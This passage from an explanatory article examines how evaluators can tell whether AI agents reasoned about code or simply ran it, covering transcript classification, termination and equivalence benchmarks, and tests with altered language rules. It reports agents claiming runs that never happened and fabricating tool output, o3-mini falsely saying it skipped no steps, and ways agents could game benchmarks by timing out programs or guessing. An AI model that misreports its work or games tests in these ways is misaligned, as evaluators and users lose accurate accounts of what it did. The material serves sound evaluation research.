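2. For each call that ran code, check whether that code included the code under test. The agent may have imported the function, copied it into a script or rewritten it. It may also have saved a script in one call and run it in another.
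3. Find the first place where the agent states an answer, and check whether a successful run of the code under test came before it.
4. Compare the runs that the agent reports with the list from step 1.

These steps sort transcripts into five classes:

| Class | What the log shows | What counts as the model's own prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No execution | No call ran any code | The final answer |
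| Auxiliary computation only | Calls ran other code, but not the code under test | The final answer, if the test allows such help |
| Answer then check | The code under test first ran after the agent had stated an answer | The first answer only |
| Run then answer | The code under test ran before the agent stated an answer | Nothing |
| Claimed run with no tool call | The agent reports a run that isn't in the log | The final answer, with the false report noted |

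In the last row's case, an interpreter can't have produced the answer if the log is complete and no code ran, even if the agent claims otherwise. The evaluator should count the false report as a separate fault.

Step 2 takes the most judgement. Searching for the function's name finds an import but misses a renamed copy or a version in another programming language. Rewriting a function takes some understanding of it, but the interpreter still computes the result, so running the rewritten version counts as running the code under test. One can check by rerunning the agent's script to see whether it prints the answer, or a value from which the answer follows directly.

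A transcript is harder to classify when the agent runs only a small fragment of the code. For the list function from the first section, a model that runs only `range(-4, 0)` gets the four index values but still has to work out how the list grows. If it runs the whole loop, it has nothing left to work out. Evaluators should decide, before they see the scores, which fragments count as running the code.

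In input prediction, the agent mostly runs the code to check a proposed input, so the evaluator should also record the agent's first proposal and how many proposals it ran.

An agent can also get the answer without running the code or reasoning about it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an agent couldn't run the R code that generates some results tables and downloaded the tables from GitHub instead. Under the five classes, a similar case in output prediction would count as "no execution". The evaluator therefore also has to check whether the answer appears in the files and web pages that the agent read, and set aside the attempts where it does.

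### Five invented transcripts

In the invented transcripts below, an agent with a shell has to predict what the list function from the first section, saved in sample.py, returns for [2, 6, 1, 3, 1]. The wrong list in transcripts C and E is the one GPT-4 gave.

| | What happens, in order | Final answer | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent reads the file, writes out the list after each round of the loop and answers. | Right | No execution |
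| B | It reads the file and runs `python3 -c "print([10, 20, 30][-2])"` to check how negative indexes work. It then writes out the list and answers. | Right | Auxiliary computation only |
| C | It reads the file and states the wrong list. It then imports the function, runs it and corrects its answer. | Right | Answer then check |
| D | It copies the function into a new script under the name g, runs the script and answers. | Right | Run then answer |
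| E | It reads the file and reports that it ran the function and got the wrong list. The log contains no such run. | Wrong | Claimed run with no tool call |

Simple text searches would misclassify some of these. A search for "python3" in the commands would flag B, even though B never ran the function. A search for commands that import from sample.py would find C but miss D.

The score depends on which classes the evaluator counts:

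| What the evaluator counts | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every final answer | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| A and B only | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| A, B and E | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| A, B, E and the first answer in C | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The usual score is 80%, but only half of the known predictions were right. Counting only A and B gives 100% because it leaves out both wrong predictions. Transcript D contains no prediction, so the share of right predictions across all five attempts could be 40% or 60%. This is the unknown *r*₁ from the earlier formula, and classifying the transcripts doesn't determine it.

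The first answer in C may also understate what the model can do, because an agent that expects to run the code has little reason to be careful with its first guess.

### Classifying tool calls automatically

Large tests produce too many transcripts to read by hand. For *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) wrote a parser that labels tool calls by fixed rules. They applied it to 143,209 transcripts from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent issues in open-source projects. The transcripts cover 117 models in 125 combinations of model, harness and settings.

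The parser assigns each call one of ten types:

- exploring the project
- searching it
- reading a file
- changing a file
- running formal tests
- inspecting changes, for example with git diff
- building software or handling packages
- other operations
- no operation on the project
- unknown

The only code runs that the parser gives their own type are those of a recognised test framework, such as pytest. A command that imports one function and prints its result has no separate type, so the type alone can't distinguish it from auxiliary computation. Badertdinov and Golubev built the parser to compare how agents work on repairs, where this distinction matters less. For a program-reasoning benchmark, an evaluator would have to add a type for runs of the code under test and give the parser that code so that it can recognise copies.

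Counting Python commands is misleading because agents also use Python to edit files. In the same general-purpose harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its recognised file edits through short Python scripts, compared with 7.7% for Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who counted every Python command as a run of the program would therefore overstate how often the agents ran it, much more for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Opus.

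To check the parser, Badertdinov and Golubev took 500 calls from transcripts that they hadn't used while writing the rules. Six language models labelled the calls without seeing the parser's output. A label became the reference if at least five of the six models agreed on it.

| What the parser labels | Calls with a reference label | Parser agrees with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | 94.0% | 82.4% |
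| Kind of file affected | 96.6% | 77.0% |
| Kind of change to a file | 98.2% | 68.8% |
| Way of reading a file | 99.0% | 96.6% |

The parser disagreed with the six models on the type of about one call in six. The sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous calls, so the disagreement may be lower on ordinary ones. But the models may share mistakes, and there were no human labels to check them against. The audit also didn't test whether the parser misses operations altogether. A single missed run can put a program-reasoning transcript in the wrong class, so evaluators should check by hand a sample of the transcripts that the parser marks as having no run.

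### Looking for reasoning in the text

A parser of this kind skips the text an agent writes between its tool calls. Before building DeskCheck, Liu and colleagues examined that text in 7,955 transcripts from six harnesses, covering issue-fixing tasks in three SWE-bench benchmarks.

They define code reasoning as reasoning about how a piece of a program behaves when it runs, before the agent takes any action. The input can be a specific value or a general one, such as "any empty list". Describing what a file is for doesn't count, but working out what a loop does to an empty list does. The definition has five categories:

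- the values of variables
- which functions call which
- loops
- conditions
- return values and errors

To find such passages, Liu and colleagues first selected the steps in which the agent's reasoning mentioned some element of code. Claude Fable 5 then decided whether each step belonged to one of the five categories, gave it a more specific label where possible, and wrote a text pattern for finding similar passages. Searching for these patterns helped catch examples the model had missed. This process identified 12 specific forms of code reasoning, and 66.95% of transcripts contained at least one of them.

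Three people checked a random sample of 120 transcripts, half of which the automated method had marked as containing code reasoning. They sometimes disagreed about whether a transcript contained code reasoning, or about which kind. Their agreement was 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Their majority vote agreed more closely with the automated method, at 0.87.

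| Automated result | Transcripts checked | Confirmed by the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Contains code reasoning | 60 | 59 |
| Contains none | 60 | 53 |

The method therefore missed code reasoning more often than it falsely detected it. If the same error rates hold for all the transcripts, the true share is about 70%.

Agents solved 69.84% of the issues when their transcripts contained code reasoning and 50.81% when they did not. Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap, since code reasoning was more common on difficult tasks (70.5%) than on easy ones (63.9%). But the comparison mixes models and harnesses of different strength. The association was very strong within mini-SWE-agent and only just statistically significant within OpenHands and Claude Code.

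These figures measure how often agents reason about code, whether or not they also run it. If an agent correctly predicts what a loop will do and then runs the loop anyway, its transcript would count towards the 66.95%. The evaluator still has to check the order of events in the log to find out whether reasoning produced the answer.

### Reports of runs that never happened

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can report output that didn't come from a run. In a "phantom invocation", the agent claims to have run a command that isn't in the transcript and invents the result. In "fabricated output", the agent sees that a tool call has failed but presents it as successful.

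Chat models without an interpreter have also claimed to run code. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked a model to show the result of some code. The model replied "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code" and supplied plausible output. Such output can be correct for short, familiar programs, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model ran the code.

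*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often 13 models reported results from tools they hadn't used. The simulated tools covered calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. A simple rule flagged a transcript if the log contained no tool output but the final answer included a result that only a tool could have provided. The flagged share ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

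Gurram compared the rule's labels with GPT-4.1-mini's on 734 transcripts without a tool call. GPT-4.1-mini also flagged 96.4% of the cases that the rule flagged, but the rule found only 66.3% of the cases that GPT-4.1-mini flagged. The true rates may therefore be higher, although no human has checked either set of labels.

Much of the problem came from the harness. When a model wrote a command and a final answer in the same reply, the harness accepted the answer and ended the attempt without running the command. This happened in 462 of the 469 transcripts in which the commercial models made no tool call. A reader who sees the command followed by an answer could easily assume that the command ran, since only the missing tool output shows that it didn't.

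A different interface can change this behaviour considerably. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of transcripts in this harness and in 93.5% with a built-in format for tool calls. The rates therefore apply to particular combinations of model and harness, and most of the models are now old. The problem also occurs with real tools. In a smaller test whose tools included a Python interpreter, 11.6% of attempts produced a confident answer without a successful tool call, compared with 13.8% for the same tasks with simulated tools.

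Newer models still invent results in some settings. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6. This doesn't show how often current models falsely claim to have run a program, and there seems to be no published rate for program-reasoning benchmarks.

Ordinary scoring does little to discourage agents from inventing outputs. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that common tool-use benchmarks give the same score to an invented output and an honest report of failure if both lead to a wrong answer. In output prediction, inventing an output can even raise an agent's score. If a missing package stops the program from running, an agent that reports the failure and gives no answer gets no credit, while one that makes up a plausible output may happen to be right.

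### What the transcript leaves out

A log can also be incomplete. Some companies run tools such as a Python interpreter on their own servers, so the evaluator's harness never handles the commands. It records them only if the company's reply lists them and the harness saves that part of the reply. The safest approach is to switch these tools off or use a test question to confirm that their calls appear in the log. A transcript may also omit work that an agent passes to other agents. For example, R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's "ultra mode" divides work among subagents. One of them could run the program while the main transcript shows only its conclusion.

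Hidden reasoning can make code reasoning look rarer than it is. Liu and colleagues could not see the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, so they could analyse only the thoughts that the models wrote openly. They found code reasoning in 9% to 22% of GPT-5.2's transcripts in mini-SWE-agent, depending on task difficulty. Some of the other transcripts may involve code reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can see. However, hidden reasoning is unlikely to be the only cause of low rates, since Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands reached only 22% to 33%.

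If no code ran, hidden reasoning doesn't change how the transcript is classified. If code did run, the model may have first worked out the answer in hidden reasoning and then run the program to check it. The visible transcript would show only a run followed by an answer, so the procedure would classify it as "run then answer" instead of "answer then check" and miss the model's prediction.

Visible reasoning can also be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini a program that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427 by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on. They told it to carry out every step as written and then report whether it had skipped any. A comment in the code wrongly implied that the number was prime.

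Running the code prints the number's factors, [1861, 3407], after trying 1,860 divisors. o3-mini almost always found no factors and concluded that the number was prime. In one example, which Halstead and Westover picked because it was so blatant, o3-mini acknowledged skipping steps in the summary of its reasoning but told the user that it had skipped none. When they removed a misleading comment, the model made the same mistake about as often but was much less likely to claim that it had done a full search.

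They suggest that training may have encouraged these claims. During part of the training, another model graded the replies without seeing the reasoning behind them, so a reply that claimed to have followed the instructions could score better than one that admitted a shortcut, as long as the answer looked right. They also consider a more innocent explanation: the model may treat a request to check some 2,500 numbers by hand as an invitation to pretend, because the request is so unreasonable. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

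The problem may be getting worse in at least one respect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has lower "monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which means roughly that its behaviour is harder to judge from its reasoning and other output.

When a model writes out its steps, an evaluator can compare them with the execution trace. If the steps contain an error that should have changed the result but the final answer is right, the model probably didn't get the answer from those steps, unless it corrected the error without writing that it did. Steps that match the trace are better evidence of reasoning, though a model could still produce them after settling on its answer.

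### Comparing short and long executions

If the log is missing or incomplete, the scores provide some evidence of whether the agent ran the code. Models without tools usually do worse as executions get longer, as results on the checkpoint benchmark showed, but an interpreter handles a thousand rounds of a simple loop as reliably as five. So an evaluator can give an agent the same programs with short and long inputs and see whether its accuracy falls on the long ones.

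The earlier formula turns this into an estimate of *e*, the share of questions on which the agent ran the code. Suppose that this share and the accuracy of runs, *x*, are the same for short and long inputs. Write *r*ₛ and *r*ₗ for the model's reasoning accuracy on the two kinds of input, and *S*ₛ and *S*ₗ for the agent's scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes *x*:

*S*ₛ − *S*ₗ = (1 − *e*)(*r*ₛ − *r*ₗ)

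For example, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 93% right on short inputs and 77% on long ones without tools, a drop of 16 points. If an agent built on the same model dropped by only 4 points on the same questions, 1 − *e* would be 4/16, so the agent would have run the code on about 75% of them.

The main weakness is the assumption that the agent runs the code equally often for short and long cases. A sensible agent would run it more often for long ones. Suppose the agent reasons about every short case and runs the code for 60% of the long ones, with 99% accuracy when it does. If it scores 93% on short cases and about 90% on long ones, the formula gives *e* as about 82%. With equal numbers of short and long cases, the agent actually ran the code for only 30% of them.

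Accuracy can also stay level when the agent never runs the code. The agent may find a shortcut, such as the formula *k*(*k* + 1) for the loop in the earlier example, or the programs may be so easy that it gets nearly everything right at both lengths. An agent that always runs the code can still do worse on long cases if the program exceeds a time limit, the harness cuts off a long output, or the agent miscopies the output.

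The estimate is also imprecise. Suppose the 4-point drop came from 400 pairs of questions, and the agent got exactly one question right in 40 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 1 to 7 points, so *e* could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. That range doesn't include uncertainty in the model-only scores, which must come from the same questions and reasoning setting.

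The method describes a set of attempts and can't show whether the agent ran the code in any particular one. For a single attempt, a wrong answer can tell you more than a right one. Suppose an agent says it ran the factorisation program above. If it reports that 6,340,427 is prime, that answer can't have come from a successful run of the unchanged program. If it reports the correct factors, 1861 and 3407, it may have run the program or found them some other way.

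## Which questions about a program cannot be answered by running it?

Evaluators have less need to search transcripts for runs when running the program can't settle the question. Runs often can't settle universal properties, which are claims about all inputs, such as that a program always halts or that two programs are equivalent. A single input can show that two programs differ, but no finite number of runs can prove that they always agree when the possible inputs are unlimited.

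### A loop that may never stop

The following Python loop takes a whole number x:

```
while x != 0:
    x = x - 2
```

A timeout can't distinguish a slow program from one that runs forever. For example, a loop might subtract 2 from x until x equals 0. If x starts at 4, it becomes 2 and then 0, so a single run proves that the loop halts for 4. If x starts at 3, it becomes 1, −1, −3 and so on, and never reaches 0. Someone who stops the program after five seconds knows only that it hasn't finished yet. They would see the same thing if x started at 1,000,000,000,000, although the loop would then halt after 500 billion rounds, which take Python hours.

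Subtracting 2 from an odd number gives another odd number, and 0 is even, so the loop never halts for 3 or any other odd x. It also runs forever for negative even numbers. For example, −4 becomes −6, then −8, and never reaches 0. The loop halts only for 0 and for positive even numbers, which fall by 2 each round until they reach 0.

The answer also depends on how the language handles whole numbers. Python's have no size limit, but in a language whose 32-bit numbers wrap around from the lowest value to the highest, −4 would fall to −2,147,483,648, jump to 2,147,483,646 and eventually reach 0. An odd x would still never reach 0, but it would return to its starting value after 2,147,483,648 rounds.

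A repeat like this proves that the loop never ends, because a program with no random or outside input always does the same thing from the same state. *A shallow dive into the depths of non-termination checking for C programs* (Metta, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searches for repeated states. In one of its examples, a loop counts up from 0 but resets its counter whenever it reaches 2, so it soon returns to an earlier state. If the tool finds no repeat within a set number of rounds, it has ruled out repeats only up to that limit.

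An agent could also find a repeated state by recording every variable during an ordinary run. This wouldn't work for the Python loop above, because x keeps decreasing and no state occurs twice. *DynamiTe* (2020) uses values recorded during runs to look for a set of states that a loop can't leave. For this loop, the odd numbers are such a set. An agent can find a candidate set from runs, but proving that the loop never leaves it requires reasoning about every state in the set.

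### Why no method works for every program

Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. With such an algorithm, someone could write a program D that reads a program's text and determines whether that program halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if the program would halt, and halts if it wouldn't. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm can't exist.

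Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does, such as whether it ever prints 7, and not on its text, such as whether it contains the word "while". It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Program equivalence is undecidable for the same reason.

These theorems rule out a single method that always gives the right answer, but a particular case can still be settled, as the argument about odd numbers showed. Verification tools prove what they can and return "unknown" for the rest. Some very short programs are extremely hard to analyze. One repeatedly halves *n* if it is even or replaces it with 3*n* + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. Whether it stops for every positive starting number is the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians tried for decades to settle without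 success. A benchmark can still include questions about termination if its designers know the answer for each program.

### Can models tell whether a program halts?

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025, an international competition for verification tools. About 66% of the programs halt on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one input. The models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown".

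With "does not terminate", the model also had to give a witness, meaning evidence that a separate program can check. Here the witness was a graph of program states and steps containing a cycle, which represents an endless run. UAutomizer, one of the competing tools, checked whether the program could really follow it. Sultan and colleagues used the competition's scoring rule:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
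| Correct "terminates" | 2 |
| Correct "does not terminate" with a valid witness | 1 |
| Correct "does not terminate" without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

They scored the models both on a single answer per program and on ten answers per program, where any disagreement changed the result to "unknown". The last column below shows how many of a model's correct "does not terminate" answers came with a valid witness.

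| Model or tool | Single answer | Ten answers | Valid witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | | |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | | |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | | |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| Code World Model | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

The maximum was 4,079. With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to PROTON, the best tool, although the models and tools had different computing resources. The same three tools again took the top three places in SV-COMP (2026). Newer models seem to have no published results on this test.

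GPT-5 could score so well with so few valid witnesses because a correct "terminates" answer earns twice as many points as a correct "does not terminate" answer and needs no proof. Without the competition's weighting of program categories, correct "terminates" answers account for about 79% of the available points.

An invalid witness doesn't show that the model guessed. Most rejected witnesses had the right format but described a path that UAutomizer didn't accept, and the real competition uses several checkers. Witnesses also seem more likely to fail on longer programs. Programs averaged about 4,900 tokens (pieces of text) when GPT-5's witness was valid and 10,400 when it failed. On 40 short programs, Claude's witnesses were valid 80% of the time.

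Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of witness, a formula describing exactly the inputs on which the program runs forever. For the loop above, the formula is "x is odd or x < 0". "x is odd" alone would be wrong because it leaves out −4. A theorem prover compares the model's formula with one written by a person. Claude gave the exact formula 87% of the time on the 40 short programs and 77% of the time on 40 others with products or squares of variables. Some of its wrong formulas on the second set covered only some of the inputs on which the program runs forever.

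### Timeouts as evidence

*CWM* includes a similar test called HaltEval-prelim, with 230 Python programs translated from C. Half of them halt on every input. The model answers "terminates" or names an input on which the program runs forever. If the program is labeled "does not terminate", the grader runs it on the input the model named and gives credit if it hasn't finished after five seconds. If the program is labeled "terminates", naming an input gets no credit, however long the program runs on it.

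This rule avoids treating every slow program as endless, but a wrong input can still earn credit. For the loop above, a model could answer 1,000,000,000,000 and get full credit, although the loop eventually halts for that number. Meta's team acknowledges that the scoring may be too generous.

With reasoning, Code World Model and Qwen3-32B both scored about 94% at predicting whether programs terminate. When they answered directly, they scored 37% and 49%, no better than the 50% they would have scored by always answering "terminates". The team had expected the task to be hard and urges caution about the high scores. The test programs are small and self-contained, and in real software, loops that halt outnumber endless ones by hundreds or thousands to one.

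An agent with an interpreter could probably do well on HaltEval-prelim without understanding the programs. It could run each one on a few hundred inputs, name the first input that takes longer than five seconds, and answer "terminates" if none does. On the loop above, it would find the input 1 almost immediately. This strategy would fail only if a halting program was slow or if the inputs that make a program run forever were rare.

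There seem to be no published scores on either termination test for a baseline that uses only timeouts or random inputs. The closest result is from VeriFuzz, a tool built around automatic test generation. Metta, Yeduru and colleagues report in *VeriFuzz 1.4* that it won the termination category of SV-COMP 2023, but they had added special techniques for checking termination and non-termination, so the result doesn't show how well testing alone would do. PROTON uses VeriFuzz's termination check when it finds no repeated state, according to *PROTON*.

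There is also a theoretical reason to expect timeouts to work well. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* argues that few programs run for a very long time and then stop. However, that result concerns programs for an abstract machine, and benchmark designers can deliberately include programs that take a long time to stop.

### Are two programs equivalent?

EquiBench asks whether two programs always produce the same output. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, built it from 2,400 pairs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs. The prompt defines equivalence for the category and asks for only "yes" or "no", so guessing scores 50%. These are the best scores among the 17 models they tested:

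| Category | How the researchers made the pairs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| C programs | Removed code that had no effect, or code that did | 68.8% |
| CUDA (code for graphics chips) | Arranged one calculation in two ways, or paired two different calculations | 62.3% |
| x86-64 assembly | Used an optimiser's rewrites that passed formal verification, or ones that failed tests | 84.5% |
| Python, different algorithms | Paired two accepted contest solutions, or an accepted and a rejected one | 84.2% |
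| Python, renamed variables | Renamed the variables in contest solutions | 91.5% |
| Python, both changes | Combined different algorithms with renamed variables | 83.2% |

The published version of *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 models and reports best scores of 63.8% and 76.2% in the two hardest categories.

A model can score near 50% by favoring one answer rather than guessing at random. On CUDA code, o3-mini judged 90.5% of the inequivalent program pairs correctly but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. Equivalent CUDA programs can look very different, and the model tended to call such pairs inequivalent.

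A newer study, *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026), found that 216 of the 1,200 Python pairs were wrongly labelled "equivalent". The researchers built an agent that looks for inputs on which two programs might differ and predicts what each would return. They then ran both programs to check the predictions.

In one case, both programs add up the first *n* digits after the decimal point of a fraction. For the first 16 such digits of 10/3, the answer should be 16 × 3 = 48. One program does exact long division and prints 48. The other uses Python's floating-point division, which gives 10/3 as 3.3333333333333335, and prints 50.

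The labels were wrong because the benchmark relied on a finite number of runs. Li, Wei and colleagues treated two contest solutions as equivalent if the contest had accepted both, and warned that the contest's tests might miss bugs. The audit contradicted 111 of the 200 "equivalent" labels in the category with different algorithms, and 105 of 200 in the category that combines both changes.

Because of these errors, a perfect reasoner would disagree with at least 111 of the 400 labels in the first of those categories and score at most 72.3%. If both studies used the same pairs, o3-mini, which scored 84.2%, got credit for at least 48 wrong answers. More labels could be wrong, because the researchers who audited them checked only pairs that their agent had flagged.

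Kachroo and colleagues also examined 331 agent-written patches that passed all the tests in SWE-bench Verified. For 94 of them, they found an input on which the patch behaved differently from the reference fix. Patches that pass the same tests can therefore behave differently on other inputs, although a difference from the reference fix isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Why yes-or-no answers reward guessing

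An agent can score well on an equivalence benchmark without proving that any two programs are equivalent. Suppose a made-up benchmark has correct labels and equal numbers of equivalent and inequivalent pairs. An agent runs each pair on random inputs and answers "inequivalent" if the outputs ever differ and "equivalent" otherwise. If the inputs reveal a difference in 90% of the inequivalent pairs, the agent gets 45% of the benchmark right by finding differences and another 50% by guessing "equivalent", for a score of 95%.

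Penalties for wrong answers can discourage such guessing, but not when the agent is confident enough. Under SV-COMP's rule, answering "terminates" raises the expected score if the agent is more than 94% sure (32/34). Suppose the made-up benchmark used the same points for "equivalent". When the agent found no difference, the pair would be equivalent with a probability of 91% (50/55), so it should answer "unknown". If its inputs exposed 95% of the inequivalent pairs, the probability would rise to 95%, and it should guess "equivalent".

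An agent can also try every possible input if there are few enough. An 8-bit input has 256 possible values, and a 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion, which fast code can work through. Trying every 64-bit input would take nearly 600 years at a billion runs per second.

Requiring a witness stops the agent from getting credit for a lucky guess. Each answer needs a different kind of evidence:

| Answer | Witness | Can runs alone supply it? |
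|---|---|---|
| The program halts on every input | A quantity that falls every round and can't fall forever | No, unless there are few inputs |
| It runs forever on some input | The input and a set of states that the program can't leave | Only if a complete state repeats |
| Two programs differ | An input that gives different outputs | Yes |
| Two programs always agree | A proof that covers every input | No, unless there are few inputs |

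If the made-up benchmark required a witness for both answers, the agent's score would fall from 95% to 45%. The agent would still earn that 45% by random testing, because it can find counterexamples by running the programs. To measure reasoning about all inputs, evaluators should therefore report scores for "equivalent" and "inequivalent" pairs separately.

### Checking a model's proof

In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models for proofs of equivalence for 200 pairs of programs in two small invented languages. A proof states how the variables of the two programs correspond at each stage. For example, if y is twice x before one program adds 1 to x and the other adds 2 to y, then y is still twice x afterwards, because y + 2 = 2(x + 1). An automatic checker tests each step and how the steps fit together.

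A model could leave some claims unproved, and its proof could still pass if an automatic solver confirmed them. The last column shows how much of the two programs these claims covered in the accepted proofs.

| Model | Correct verdict | Accepted proof | Left to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100% | 94% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 77.4% |
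| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | 94.1% |

Every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have gotten every verdict right. The proofs showed much clearer differences between the models. Skill at following single runs didn't predict how the models ranked on proofs. Qwen3.8-27B got both programs' outputs right on more than 90% of pairs but had the fewest accepted proofs.

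Some proofs failed because of their format rather than their reasoning. Opus wrote malformed proofs for 58 of the 200 pairs. When the models could revise their proofs using the checker's feedback, the overall share of accepted proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%, and Opus's share reached 97.5%.

The model may also contribute little to an accepted proof. In 38 of GPT-6-Luna's 81 accepted proofs, the solver handled every statement in both programs. The solver checks loops for only a limited number of iterations, so the claims left to it aren't always proved for every possible run.

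*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) formally checks an agent's reasoning after the agent has answered. It reports that, on 20 equivalence questions, the check caught 6 of the agent's 8 wrong answers and validated its response in 9 cases.

An agent with a shell might also call a verification tool to produce the whole witness. PROTON and UAutomizer can do this for many programs that run forever, and the agent would need to do little more than give them the file. A valid witness shows that the answer is right, but not that the model worked it out. Evaluators who want to measure the model's own reasoning therefore have to remove such tools or check the transcript for their use, even when running the code under test can't answer the question.

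## Do unfamiliar languages and altered rules keep the test valid?

Interpreters and verification tools work only for particular languages, so an evaluator could write the questions in a language with no ready-made interpreter, or change what a familiar language's symbols mean. If + means subtraction, for example, running the program in ordinary Python or C gives the wrong answer, so the model has to read the new rules and apply them itself.

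Changing a language's semantics, the rules that define what each construct does, also makes memory less useful. New inputs for existing functions, as in the tests on CRUXEval, change the answers but leave the language familiar.

This approach works well for a model without tools, but an agent that can run code can instead write an interpreter for the new rules.

### A small language with its rules in the prompt

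*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PLSemanticsBench. Its programs are in C*, a small language based on C that has integer variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else statements and while loops. The prompt gives the model a program, the grammar of C* and a complete set of formal rules.

The researchers altered the rules in two ways. In one version, pairs of operators swap meanings: + with −, * with /, < with >, == with !=, and "and" with "or". In the other, characters from the extinct Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual operators and keywords. The meanings stay the same, but the model can learn what each character stands for only from the rules.

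Take the following line, where a is 10, b is 3 and c is 2:

```
ans = ((a + b) - c);
```

| Step | Usual rules | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| Work out (a + b) | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Apply "- c" to the result | 13 − 2 = 11 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Store in ans | 11 | 9 |

A wrong answer can show which mistake the model made. A model that uses the original rules gets 11, one that applies the swap only to the first operator gets 5, and one that applies it only to the second gets 15.

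PLSemanticsBench has three tasks:

- In the final-state task, the model gives the value of every variable when the program ends.
- In the rule task, it lists the rules that apply, in order, for short programs that change no variable until their last step.
- In the trace task, it lists every rule and every intermediate state for a whole program.

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations. Small-step semantics has a separate rule for each elementary step, such as looking up a variable or adding two numbers. K semantics uses fewer, broader rules. Before the main tests, they checked whether the models could match formal rules with plain-English descriptions. Most did so almost perfectly, so unfamiliar notation alone doesn't explain the later errors.

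These are some results for the final-state task with small-step rules. The human-written programs have a median of 19 lines, while the random programs generated by software have a median of 794 lines and deeply nested loops and conditions.

| Programs | Model | Usual rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
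| | o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| | QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| | DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| Random | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 39% | 47% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| | QwQ 32B | 15% | 0% | 1% |

Thimmaiah and colleagues summarise the drops as reaching 40 to 60 points, but the range is wider. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost 92 points on human-written programs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost nothing except on long programs. The strongest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

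QwQ and DeepSeek-Qwen did fairly well with new symbols but failed almost completely when familiar operators had their meanings swapped. They could apply rules from the prompt, so most of their errors with swapped operators probably came from using the usual meanings. Writing out the steps didn't prevent this. It raised the score of an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 25% to 77% under the usual rules, but lowered it from 5% to 2% with swapped operators.

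The notation used for the rules also greatly affected some models' scores. On the same human-written programs with swapped operators, QwQ got 7% right when the prompt used small-step rules and 71% when it used K rules. A single score for "following altered rules" would hide this difference.

In the trace task, only four of the eleven models got any human-written program completely right, and the best score was 35%. The altered rules can't be the main reason for the low scores, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored that 35% with altered rules and slightly less (32%) with the usual ones. The median program takes 20 steps, and one wrong step makes the whole trace wrong, so a model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the other steps, would complete a 20-step trace correctly only 36% of the time (0.95^20).

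### Does a swapped operator test reasoning or habit?

Even someone who understands every program perfectly will make mistakes if they have to read + as minus for an hour. The drop in a model's score when operators are swapped therefore partly measures how well the model resists a habit. If the test is meant to measure the ability to follow ordinary code, this could be what Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty.

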